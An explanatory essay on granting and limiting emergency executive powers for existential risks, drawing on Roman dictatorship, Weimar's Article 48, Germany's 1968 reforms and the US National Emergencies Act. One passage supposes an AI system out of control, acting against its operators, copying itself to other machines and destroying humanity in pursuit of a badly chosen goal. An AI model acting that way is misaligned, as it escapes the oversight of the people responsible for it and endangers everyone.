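# Emergency executive powers in existential-risk crises: how to grant them and how to limit abuse

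## What emergency powers are and why an existential crisis is a hard case for them

An emergency power is one that an executive, such as a president or a prime minister and cabinet, may use only in a crisis. Most democratic constitutions provide for such powers. *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-building, lists their usual purposes, which include keeping order, protecting lives and property, and sending relief where it is most needed. For these purposes, a government may suspend some constitutional rights, shift decisions to the central executive and even delay elections.

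Emergency powers let one person or office act at once, and there is good reason to grant them when a catastrophe could unfold faster than a legislature can debate or a court can hear a case. But leaders have also used them to end democracies. A worse threat seems to justify granting more power, which gives leaders more to abuse. The conflict between acting quickly and preventing abuse is therefore sharpest for threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

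### How an emergency law works

A province on a large river might have a flood law that lets the governor order people out of their homes, close roads and commandeer buses, but only if the river passes seven metres at the capital and the weather service forecasts more rain. Those two conditions are the trigger, meaning the facts or findings that the law requires before a declaration or an emergency order is valid. The declaration is the formal act that brings the emergency powers into force, and in this province it requires the governor's signature.

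The governor's powers lapse after fourteen days unless the provincial assembly votes to renew them, a rule called a sunset clause. If the water falls on the fourth day and she keeps the roads closed anyway, the assembly can vote to end the emergency without her consent, a power called a legislative veto. Some months later, a court hears from a farmer whose fields she flooded to save the town. This is after-the-fact review, in which a court, an inquiry or a legislature examines an emergency decision after it has taken effect.

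The invented flood law follows the advice of constitutional lawyers fairly closely. In *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) treat a state of emergency as temporary by definition, with exceptional rules applying until the state has overcome the threat and normal law returns. All five authors were members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They add that a government should not declare an emergency if its ordinary powers are enough. They also want parliaments to pass the emergency law in normal times, and even the decrees to be drafted in advance where possible, so that people can debate how to balance the interests involved without a deadline.

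### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom leaves out a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. He also leaves out a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

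In 2022 the United States Congress wrote a narrower definition of existential risk, covering only human extinction, into Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*). It also defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, whether or not it could recover. Congress's examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the same two terms in a risk assessment for RAND, an American research institute.

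A worldwide tyranny that never ended but left everyone alive could well be an existential risk under Bostrom's definition, though not under the American one. On his definition, a leader who used emergency powers to rule permanently could, in the extreme case, cause the same class of catastrophe the powers were meant to prevent. Bostrom's wider definition is more useful here because it covers both the danger of granting too little power and the danger of granting too much, so we can compare them.

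### Five questions for any emergency power

Who declares the emergency, and on what evidence? What may the executive then do? When does the power end, and who reviews its use? Every grant of emergency power answers these questions somehow, if only by silence. (Some theorists, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, doubt that law can bind a leader in a real emergency at all.)

Common practice on who declares an emergency differs from what scholars advise. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *State of Emergency* covers 522 constitutions that mention emergencies, and 347 of them (67%) give the declaration to the head of state. Only 39 require both chambers of the legislature. Alivizatos and colleagues would prefer that parliament declare the emergency, or at least approve the declaration before it takes effect. In particularly urgent cases, they accept a declaration that takes effect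 at once if the executive submits it to parliament immediately and parliament can repeal it. *Regulating European emergency powers* (Fernández Arribas, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for the European Union. The European Parliament would declare the emergency and the executive would exercise the powers, so that the body gaining power does not decide when it is needed. If the Parliament could not meet in time, the heads of government could declare the emergency and the Parliament would vote afterwards.

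Legislators will find it harder to specify what evidence justifies declaring an emergency, because few threats can be measured as directly as a river's level. Fernández Arribas notes that emergency constitutions generally avoid listing threats and use broad formulas such as a threat to "the public order", since nobody can foresee every emergency. Broad formulas let governments respond to unexpected threats, but also let them declare an emergency when there isn't one. Requiring the executive to justify its decision is a partial remedy. Alivizatos and colleagues want every declaration to state its grounds and include a report on the facts and law behind it.

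According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, most emergency constitutions let the executive restrict movement, assembly and strikes and censor the press, and many let the head of state issue decrees. Drafters can list the powers the executive may use, but the list may omit the one a crisis requires. If they instead list only what the executive may not do, it has an almost unlimited choice of other measures.

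European constitutions most often limit the first declaration of emergency to 15 to 30 days. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would add an escalating majority, under which each renewal needs a larger share of the legislature than the last.

Review usually falls to the courts and usually comes afterwards, because judges need more time than an urgent threat allows. Legislatures could act sooner, but Fernández Arribas, citing the legal scholars Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, reports that they often abdicate in a crisis. The opposition mutes its criticism, and members who want to look patriotic grant whatever the executive asks for. A legislative veto therefore does little to limit the executive if members are afraid to use it.

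### Too late, or too much

An emergency law can fail in two ways. The executive may act too late, because the legislature was unready or unwilling to authorise action or because the law lacked a power the executive needed. Or the executive may get the power and abuse it. Alivizatos and colleagues argue from historical evidence that human rights abuses are greatest during emergencies, and that journalists, minorities, whistle-blowers and the political opposition are among the people most exposed. The gravest abuse is entrenchment, in which the holder uses emergency powers to become hard to remove or to make the powers permanent.

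Preventing abuse of emergency powers only partly conflicts with acting quickly. The conflict comes from checks that operate between the alarm and the first action, such as a rule that parliament must vote before the executive acts, which causes delay at the worst moment. A sunset clause, a court hearing six months later, and a decree that lawyers drafted two years earlier do not slow the first hours of the response. If a crisis would leave little time to act, designers can move much of the checking to before the alarm or after the first action.

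What remains is the decision to act on the alarm, and here a little arithmetic helps. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that a real threat arises in 0.1% of months. The government has a detector that never misses one, but it gives a false alarm in 1% of the months without a threat. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the threat is real is about 9%.

Take 10,000 months. Ten of them contain a true threat, and the detector catches all ten. Of the other 9,990, about 100 bring a false alarm. That makes 110 alarms, ten of them real, or one in eleven. The same result in a formula:

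P(threat | alarm) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

This government would hear an alarm about every seven and a half years but face a true threat only about once every 83 years. A leader who served eight years would more likely than not face an alarm, and it would very probably be false. These figures assume the detector never misses a true threat, which is better than anyone should expect.

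The leader should still not ignore the alarm, even though only one in eleven is real. Let C be the harm a measure does and L the harm it would prevent if the threat were real. Acting on every alarm does harm C each time and prevents L one time in eleven, so the measure is worth taking whenever C is less than L/11. For example, if the alarm is for a new pathogen and the measure is to ground flights for two days, eleven groundings would cost a good deal of money and anger travelers, but they would do far less harm than one pandemic.

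Two days also buy a second look. Suppose a second test, independent of the first, again never misses a true threat and wrongly confirms only 1% of false alarms. Over the same 10,000 months it would confirm all ten true threats and about one false alarm, so that roughly ten confirmed alarms in eleven would be real. The order of action follows from this. Cheap measures that the government can undo may go ahead on the first alarm, while measures it can't undo should wait for the second test. (Independence is a demanding condition. Two agencies that read the same faulty sensor amount to one test.)

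Even if L is human extinction, which makes L/11 enormous, the rule does not automatically justify every response, because a response can also do enormous harm. A nuclear launch in answer to an attack that never happened would be a catastrophe, and so would a dictatorship that never ends. A government that acted on the first alarm alone would inflict that harm for nothing ten times in eleven. The rule also compares action with inaction, but a leader must often choose between a drastic step now and a mild one that holds the threat off while people check the alarm. The arithmetic is much less reassuring where no mild step exists, as may happen with nuclear weapons, whose warning systems have produced false alarms.

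### What changes when the threat is existential

A flood is an easy case for emergency powers because everyone can see the water, the province has had floods before, and the river goes down in a few weeks. An existential crisis may be hard to see, have no precedent, and last much longer.

The most familiar difficulty is lack of time, though the time available varies widely between threats. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take less. No legislature can meet that quickly, so every check must come before or after the executive responds.

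A pathogen spreads over weeks or months. China reported the first cluster of Covid-19 cases at the end of December 2019, and the French legislature passed its law on health emergencies on 23 March 2020 (Alivizatos and colleagues). Twelve weeks was ample time for a parliament to vote, but by then the virus had spread across Europe. An engineered pathogen could be worse. Bostrom worries about an organism that combines long latency with high virulence. It might spread widely before the first patient fell ill, and most of the time for action would have passed before anyone knew of the threat.

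There is no comparable figure for an AI system out of control, meaning one that acts against its operators' intentions and that they can't reliably stop. Bostrom described an early version of the scenario, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, but he gave no timetable. Software can copy itself to another machine in minutes, and people might need days or weeks to notice. Any single number would be a guess, so a law for such cases has to work across a range from minutes to months.

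Governments also can't use trial and error to refine their emergency laws for an existential catastrophe. A province that sets its flood trigger too high can lower it after a flood, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to revise the law. Bostrom argues that all of humanity's habits for handling danger come from trial and error with wars, epidemics and earthquakes, which happened many times and left survivors. Even for Covid-19, Alivizatos and colleagues observed in May 2020 that few states, if any, seemed to find their existing emergency laws adequate. Governments wrote new ones during the crisis, which a faster or deadlier threat might not give them time to do.

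The lack of a track record also makes the evidence disputable. In the invented example, true threats arise in 0.1% of months. If the rate were 0.01%, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and if it were 1%, half would be. Nobody knows the rate for threats that have never occurred, so two honest experts could hear the same alarm and disagree by a factor of fifty about the probability that it is real. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people must base decisions on the best estimate they have.

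It is also unclear when such an emergency would end. Alivizatos and colleagues would reserve states of emergency for exceptional, short-term threats and exclude dangers that are endemic to modern societies. A missile attack fits this definition, but the knowledge of how to build a dangerous virus does not, because it remains after the first outbreak ends. A sunset clause then means either letting the power lapse while the danger persists or renewing it until the emergency exists in name only. It is probably better to keep emergency powers for the acute phase and deal with the lasting danger through ordinary laws that grant narrow powers.

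Finally, the government may have to act before any harm is visible. Scholars disagree about whether it should be able to declare an emergency at that stage. Fernández Arribas reports that some warn that mere dangers are open to dispute, which makes them easy for power-hungry politicians to manipulate. That is a good warning, but if the government waits for visible harm from an existential threat, it may be too late to do anything.

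Acting early also makes an emergency order much harder to review afterward. No catastrophe follows if the order works or if the alarm was false, so a court that looks only at the outcome can't tell a leader who prevented a catastrophe from one who invented the threat. The court needs to know what the leader knew when she signed the order, and that depends on whether anyone wrote it down at the time.

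## The Roman dictatorship and Weimar Germany's Article 48

It is an old idea to put the checks before and after an emergency so that they do not slow the response. For about three centuries the Roman Republic met its worst crises by naming a dictator, an official who took command at once and resigned when he had finished. This arrangement held until generals with loyal armies took over the title. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, let its president act first and gave parliament the right to cancel what he had done. That safeguard failed within two days in July 1930, and West Germany's emergency provisions of 1968 are largely a repair of it.

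### How Rome appointed a dictator

Two consuls, elected for a year, normally led Rome, and each could veto the other. This made it hard for either to become a king, but it could also leave the city without a decision while an enemy army approached. A dictator broke the deadlock. According to Devereaux (2022) in *Collections*, the Senate usually advised the consuls to name one. The advice did not bind them, but they resisted it only once, in 431 BC. If both consuls were in the city and could not agree on whom to name, they drew lots to decide which of them would choose.

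A Roman dictatorship could begin and end quickly. After Hannibal's army killed much of the Senate at Cannae in 216 BC, a consul returned from the Roman army in Apulia to appoint a dictator who would fill the empty seats. According to *Dictator senatui legendo*, the consul rose the next night, took the auspices (a ritual to learn whether the gods approved) and named Marcus Fabius Buteo. Buteo enrolled 177 new senators and resigned at once.

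A Roman consul could name anyone dictator except himself. Because the dictator would outrank him, he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Fernández Arribas wants the European Parliament to declare emergencies for the same reason. However, a consul who wanted the job could ask his colleague to name him. The rule also didn't guarantee a good choice. In 249 BC the Senate told Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a naval battle, to name a dictator, and in anger he named a former slave he had freed. The appointment was valid, but the outrage forced the new dictator to resign.

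Every dictator had a stated task. The most common was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Others had to put down sedition, hold elections while the consuls were away, or hammer a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple as protection against plague. A dictator had almost complete power within his task and much less outside it. Lucius Manlius Capitolinus, who became dictator in 363 BC to drive the nail, began raising troops for a war instead. His opponents made him resign before he could begin the campaign, and he faced prosecution the following year.

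While a dictator held office, no consul could veto him, and Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, describes him as free "to punish everyone without appeal". (Historians doubt this was always true, because some ancient accounts record appeals against dictators inside the city.) Other checks remained. The consuls and lesser magistrates kept their offices, the Senate had to authorise spending from the treasury, and a dictator who wanted a new law had to put it to an assembly. Devereaux adds that the dictator had no power over the tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them and who could obstruct almost any public business.

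A speaker in Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (36.34) recalls that earlier Romans never appointed a dictator for longer than six months, and that only one ever served outside Italy. In Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, a speaker mocks an official for clinging to office by contrasting him with dictators who resigned within twenty days. But the legal historian Marc de Wilde examined the 94 recorded dictators and found six who stayed well beyond six months, apparently without controversy. He thinks the real rule was that a dictator should leave as soon as he was no longer needed, and that dictators followed it mainly because of *fides*, the public trust that a magistrate could not betray without disgrace.

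Other historians put more weight on law. New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* presents Benjamin Straumann's argument that the dictatorship was subject to constitutional rules that were harder to change than ordinary ones. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to copy the Roman office, because a modern legislature that enacts a six-month limit can't also make politicians ashamed to break it.

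### A clean record, and then Sulla

In *Dictator*, Wilson counts at least 85 uses of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries, or roughly one every three and a half years. None of those dictators seized control of the state, and Devereaux argues that they lacked the means. If a dictator had stayed past his term, the other magistrates would have stopped cooperating with him. His soldiers were a citizen militia who would have had to help him abolish the assemblies in which they voted, and he rarely commanded them long enough to win their personal loyalty.

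This record is impressive, but a little less so than it looks. Romans began writing history long after the first dictatorships, so the early cases mix legend with fact. Many later dictators had only the low-risk job of presiding over an election, as happened twenty times during the first two wars against Carthage. The sample is also small. If each dictator had a 2% chance of turning on the Republic, the chance of 85 in a row without a coup would be 0.98 to the power of 85, or about 18%. The record therefore can't rule out a 2% risk, which would be far too high for a power that a state used every few years.

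Rome appointed no dictators for 120 years after 202 BC, most likely because its wars had moved overseas. Armies in Greece or Spain needed commanders for years, so Rome sent proconsuls, who held a consul's powers in a distant province with no colleague to veto them. The Senate found another way to deal with crises at home. In 121 BC it passed a decree urging a consul to defend the state, and he used force against the reformer Gaius Gracchus and his followers. Unlike a dictator's appointment, the decree set no specific task and no early end date. It suspended no law, but it lent moral support to extra-legal action, meaning action that an official takes knowing it is unlawful, in the hope that others will excuse it later.

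In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured Rome in a civil war. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate chose an interrex, a caretaker whose only job was to hold an election. Sulla made him propose a law naming Sulla dictator to reform the constitution, with no time limit. Around the same time, Sulla addressed the Senate within earshot of soldiers who were killing six thousand prisoners, so the senators had little reason to think they could refuse him. He had his enemies hunted down, rewrote the laws, and had given up the dictatorship by 79 BC.

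Julius Caesar went further, in stages. In 49 BC he was dictator for eleven days to run elections. He took the office again for about a year in 48, for ten years in 46, and for life early in 44. Senators murdered him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the dictatorship.

Devereaux regards the dictatorships of Sulla and Caesar as a new office with an old name, since neither man obtained it in the customary way. Machiavelli likewise insisted that a real dictator held office for a limited time and could not remake the state. Both are probably right that the old dictatorship did not bring down the Republic. But the name was useful to Sulla and Caesar, because it made unlimited power look like something Rome had lived with many times. By 82 BC, when nobody alive had ever seen a dictator resign, the custom behind the name had lost its force.

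### Article 48 and the right of repeal

The Weimar constitution gave emergency powers to the president, whom voters elected to a seven-year term. Under Article 48, if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take the measures necessary to restore them, with the army's help if needed. He could also suspend seven basic rights, covering personal liberty, the home, private correspondence, expression, assembly, association and property. Another clause let him use the army against any German state that failed in its duties to the national government.

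Article 48 included safeguards. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each order. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, without delay and withdraw any measure if a majority there demanded it. This form of legislative veto applied to single measures, not to an emergency as a whole. The article required no vote beforehand and contained no sunset clause. It left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

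Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, invoked Article 48 on 136 occasions by the usual count. He used it against uprisings from the left and the right and, during the hyperinflation of 1923, to manage the economy. By then the "measures" taken under Article 48 included decrees with the force of law on subjects far from public order. The republic survived, and normal lawmaking resumed in 1924. An observer in 1928 could reasonably have concluded that the safeguards worked.

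### How the safeguard failed in July 1930

The weak point was Article 25, which let the president dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within 30 days of the election. A president could therefore issue decrees for up to three months while nobody could demand their repeal. A standing committee of the old Reichstag remained, but it had only the powers of a committee of inquiry.

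Ebert's successor was Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal. In March 1930 the last cabinet with a Reichstag majority broke up in a dispute over unemployment insurance. Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning chancellor, although Brüning had no majority, on the understanding that Article 48 would be available if the Reichstag rejected Brüning's bills.

On 16 July the Reichstag rejected a central part of Brüning's budget by 256 votes to 193. Hindenburg put the budget into force by emergency decree the same day. On 18 July the Reichstag voted 236 to 222 to demand repeal, as Article 48 allowed. Brüning at once read out an order from Hindenburg dissolving the Reichstag. The decrees lapsed, but on 26 July Hindenburg issued a new one that repeated much of their content and added to it. The next Reichstag did not meet until 13 October.

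Parliament rejected the plan as a bill and then repealed it as a decree, yet it became law within ten days. Brüning's government also interpreted Article 48's public order condition very loosely, since a lost budget vote posed little threat to public order.

The election of 14 September then made it harder for parliament to use the safeguard again. The Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77. The Social Democrats, who had proposed the repeal in July, now helped to vote down further repeal motions, fearing that another election would bring in still more Nazis. The Reichstag could still legally cancel decrees, but the members most likely to do so had the most to lose from the dissolution that would follow. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, openly citing the danger that it would demand the repeal of his latest emergency decree.

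Historians' totals differ a little, mainly for 1932, but a typical count of laws and decrees runs as follows.

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

If anything, these numbers understate the change, because one decree could cover as much as many laws. A decree of December 1931, for example, cut wages, rents and interest rates.

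### From Prussia to the Enabling Act

Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population, by far the country's largest police force, and a government led by Social Democrats. On 20 July 1932 Franz von Papen, who had replaced Brüning as chancellor, used a decree under Article 48 to remove that government and take charge of Prussia himself. His pretext was a street battle three days earlier in which 18 people had died.

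The Prussian ministers sued rather than resist by force. Carl Schmitt was among the lawyers for the national government. In October the constitutional court ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties, but that the president could temporarily transfer the state's powers to restore public security. The ministers recovered some formal rights but not control of the police. As a result, when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over the Prussian police without having to overthrow the state government.

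On 27 February 1933 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. The government blamed a Communist conspiracy, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending, "until further notice", all seven rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend. The Reichstag Fire Decree also let the national government take over the powers of the states. Police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents and could hold them without bringing them before a judge. The decree remained in force until 1945.

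The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 was a constitutional amendment and did not rest on Article 48. Passing it required two-thirds of the deputies to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. The Act allowed the cabinet to make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. It passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against. The 81 Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or in exile, and Nazi stormtroopers lined the hall during the vote.

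The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but a Reichstag without opposition parties renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943. Two-thirds majorities and expiry dates are standard remedies for the abuse of emergency power. Both failed here because the government could already arrest the people who would have voted no, a power it had obtained under Article 48 three weeks before the act passed.

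### How far Article 48 was to blame

There are good reasons to doubt that Article 48 destroyed German democracy. President Ebert used the same article in arguably worse conditions, and the republic recovered. The Depression is another reason for doubt, since it had left about six million Germans out of work by early 1932. After the election of July 1932, Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag. They could vote down any government and would never have formed one together, so parliament would have been deadlocked whatever emergency powers the constitution granted. Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor with his ordinary power of appointment, at the urging of conservatives who thought they could control him.

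In the 1950s, German historians began to argue about Brüning's rule by decree. Werner Conze thought that the parties had already failed by 1930 and that Brüning was trying to cope with the result. Karl Dietrich Bracher saw rule by decree as the first stage of the republic's destruction.

The timing partly supports Bracher. In July 1930 the Nazis had 12 seats, and that Reichstag could have sat until 1932. Brüning and Hindenburg chose to dissolve it as unemployment was rising, which gave the Nazis their breakthrough. Article 48 also made compromise less urgent, because Hindenburg's circle could plan a government without the Social Democrats and the parties could leave unpopular cuts to the president. Conze's defenders can fairly reply that a coalition in the summer of 1930 might have collapsed within months anyway, and nobody can show otherwise.

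On balance, Article 48 strongly influenced how the crisis ended, though it did not cause it. It was most dangerous in combination with the president's powers to choose the chancellor and to dissolve the Reichstag, the only body that could cancel his decrees. Once the Reichstag was dissolved, the republic's survival depended on the judgement of President Hindenburg, who was 85 when he appointed Hitler, and of the few people he listened to.

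### The repair of 1968

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, dealt with part of this problem by making the president a largely ceremonial figure and restricting his power to dissolve parliament. It lacked full rules for war until 1968, when parliament added them despite protests from students and trade unionists who feared a second Article 48. The most important new provisions concern a "state of defence", and many of them correspond to failures that occurred between 1930 and 1933.

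Germany's current constitution allows a state of defence to be declared only if German territory is under armed attack or an attack is directly imminent. The government can request the declaration but cannot make it. The Bundestag, the lower house, makes it with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The Bundestag must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including at least half of all its members. Command of the armed forces then passes from the defence minister to the chancellor, and the national government may give orders to the states.

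If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a Joint Committee stands in for it. The committee has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength and one from each of the 16 states. The Bundestag's 32 may not include members of the government. The committee needs the same two-thirds majority to declare a state of defence, and another two-thirds vote finding that parliament is unable to meet before it can take over the powers of both houses. It may not amend the Basic Law or suspend any part of it. Parliament can repeal the committee's laws at any time, and they expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. A committee like this could have demanded the repeal of Hindenburg's decree of 26 July 1930.

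An attack might leave no time for even 48 people to vote. If an attack is already under way and the responsible bodies can't act at once, the Basic Law treats the declaration as having been made when the attack began, so the response can start immediately. The president announces the time the attack began as soon as circumstances allow. This rule is safer than it may sound because it requires a real attack, not just a warning. In the first minutes, however, the government would have to judge whether the attack was real, and no court or committee could correct a mistake before the government acted.

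Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, which prevents a repeat of Brüning and Hindenburg's dissolution of the Reichstag. If the Bundestag's term would expire during the emergency, it continues until six months after the emergency ends. Nobody may impair the position or the work of the Federal Constitutional Court or its judges. The Joint Committee can change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is needed to keep it working.

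A state of defence is much easier to end than to start, which is sensible. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can end it at any time by ordinary majority, and must do so once its conditions no longer exist. But a state of defence has no expiry date, so parliament never has to vote to continue it. A government with a loyal majority could keep it going, and so postpone the next election, unless the Constitutional Court stepped in.

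The narrow trigger also has a drawback. A pandemic does not count as an armed attack, however many people it kills, and Germany fought Covid-19 mainly under an ordinary law on infectious diseases. The Basic Law has separate rules for natural disasters and internal unrest, but they give the national government far less power than a state of defence does.

Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these provisions are untested. The closest thing to a trial was a NATO exercise in October 1966, before parliament had adopted the provisions, in which a group of parliamentarians played the Joint Committee in a bunker near Bonn. The exercise could show whether such a committee was able to meet and pass laws underground, but not whether its members would refuse a chancellor who told them the country had an hour left.

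## The United States' National Emergencies Act and the escalating-majority alternative

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the president declare an emergency alone and let Congress end it by a simple majority in each chamber. Germany's Reichstag had a similar power to demand the repeal of emergency decrees, but the German president could dissolve the Reichstag. An American president can't dissolve Congress, so Congress's power looked safer. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. A president can now veto Congress's attempt to end an emergency, and needs the support of just over a third of either chamber to sustain that veto. Under the escalating majority that Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004, an emergency would need larger and larger majorities to continue, until just over a fifth of either chamber could end it.

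### How a declaration unlocks other laws

When Congress began work on the Act, four old emergencies were still in force. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) lists Franklin Roosevelt's from the banking crisis of 1933, Harry Truman's from the Korean War, and two of Richard Nixon's, over a postal strike and the balance of payments. Truman's had become the legal basis for an embargo against Cuba. Congress wanted the Act to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely.

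The National Emergencies Act grants no emergency powers. Other statutes contain them, and they become available when the president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the declaration has no legal effect unless the president names the provisions he intends to use.

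Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) counts more than 130 of these standby powers as of July 2024. Some allow a president to shut down communications facilities, control domestic transport, suspend the Clean Air Act or seize private property. Others are minor, such as a power to waive rules on dumping garbage at sea (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

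The National Emergencies Act doesn't define a national emergency or require a president to show evidence of one, though some of the standby statutes set their own conditions. Congress left this gap knowingly. Ackerman notes that the House rejected an amendment defining an emergency, on the ground that it would restrict the president in a sudden crisis. The House also rejected a proposal to end every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it.

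At least 45 national emergencies were in force on 24 June 2026, judging by their renewal notices, according to the Brennan Center's list *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The Preamble counts 48. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, and most impose economic sanctions. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists nine from just over the first six months of Donald Trump's second term.

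### Why the three safeguards failed

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Congress may end it sooner, and each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider doing so.

A sunset clause limits an executive only if somebody else has to agree to the renewal. The Act's annual sunset clause is weak because the president can renew an emergency alone, by publishing a short notice. Some emergencies do lapse, as the 2009 swine flu declaration did when nobody renewed it, but George W. Bush's declaration of 14 September 2001 was still in force in mid-2026. Even a missed deadline may not matter much. The Brennan Center records that an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late, and the president then continued it anyway.

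The National Emergencies Act says that each house of Congress "shall meet" every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Ackerman found in 2004 that neither house had ever done so. In 1987 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, interpreted the clause as giving Congress a chance to force a vote, not a duty to hold one. Party leaders can remove even that chance. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's first tariff emergencies, so the deadline for a vote did not arrive that year.

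Congress's most important power under the National Emergencies Act was the power to end an emergency. Originally it could do so by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and does not go to the president. That changed after *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the House had used a legislative veto to overturn immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country after his student visa expired. The Supreme Court held that a vote with the effect of law must pass both chambers and then go to the president. Since the same reasoning applied to the National Emergencies Act, Congress amended it in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

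Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress votes to override.

### The border wall votes of 2019

In early 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. On 15 February he declared an emergency at the border, which allowed him to spend up to $3.6 billion more under a military construction law. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster.

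Congress tried twice that year to end the emergency.

| Date in 2019 | Step | To end it | To keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | House vote | 245 | 182 |
| 14 March | Senate vote | 59 | 41 |
| 26 March | House vote to override the veto (286 needed) | 248 | 181 |
| 25 September | Senate vote | 54 | 41 |
| 27 September | House vote | 236 | 174 |
| 17 October | Senate vote to override the veto (60 needed) | 53 | 36 |

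Under the original Act, the emergency would have ended on 14 March. Twelve Republican senators voted against Trump that day, so the opposition was not purely partisan. But the emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president, while courts were still hearing challenges to the spending. Trump declared another emergency on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Congress has had one clear success in ending a national emergency, the joint resolution that ended the Covid-19 emergency on 10 April 2023. The resolution became law only because President Biden signed it, and he had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

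### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

Most of the emergencies in force rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. This law does have a trigger, an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It lets the president freeze foreign property and block or regulate trade and payments. Presidents have also used it to keep export controls in force after the statute authorizing them had lapsed. The government used export controls against the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

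IEEPA requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before acting and to report every six months. Ackerman cites the legal scholar Jules Lobel, who found that the reports were a formality and that declarations mostly repeated the statute's wording.

No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs until Trump did so in 2025. He cited drug trafficking to justify initial tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese imports, then cited trade deficits to justify an initial 10% tariff on imports from all trading partners (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*).

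On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump's use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority reasoned that the power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). Justice Kavanaugh dissented, with Justices Thomas and Alito.

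The Court ruled on what a president may do in an emergency but did not decide whether there was one, or whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades could count as an unusual threat. The majority also did not say whether or how the government should refund what importers had already paid. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March 2026, a month after the ruling, although he had lost the tariffs he declared it to support. IEEPA still lets him ban imports.

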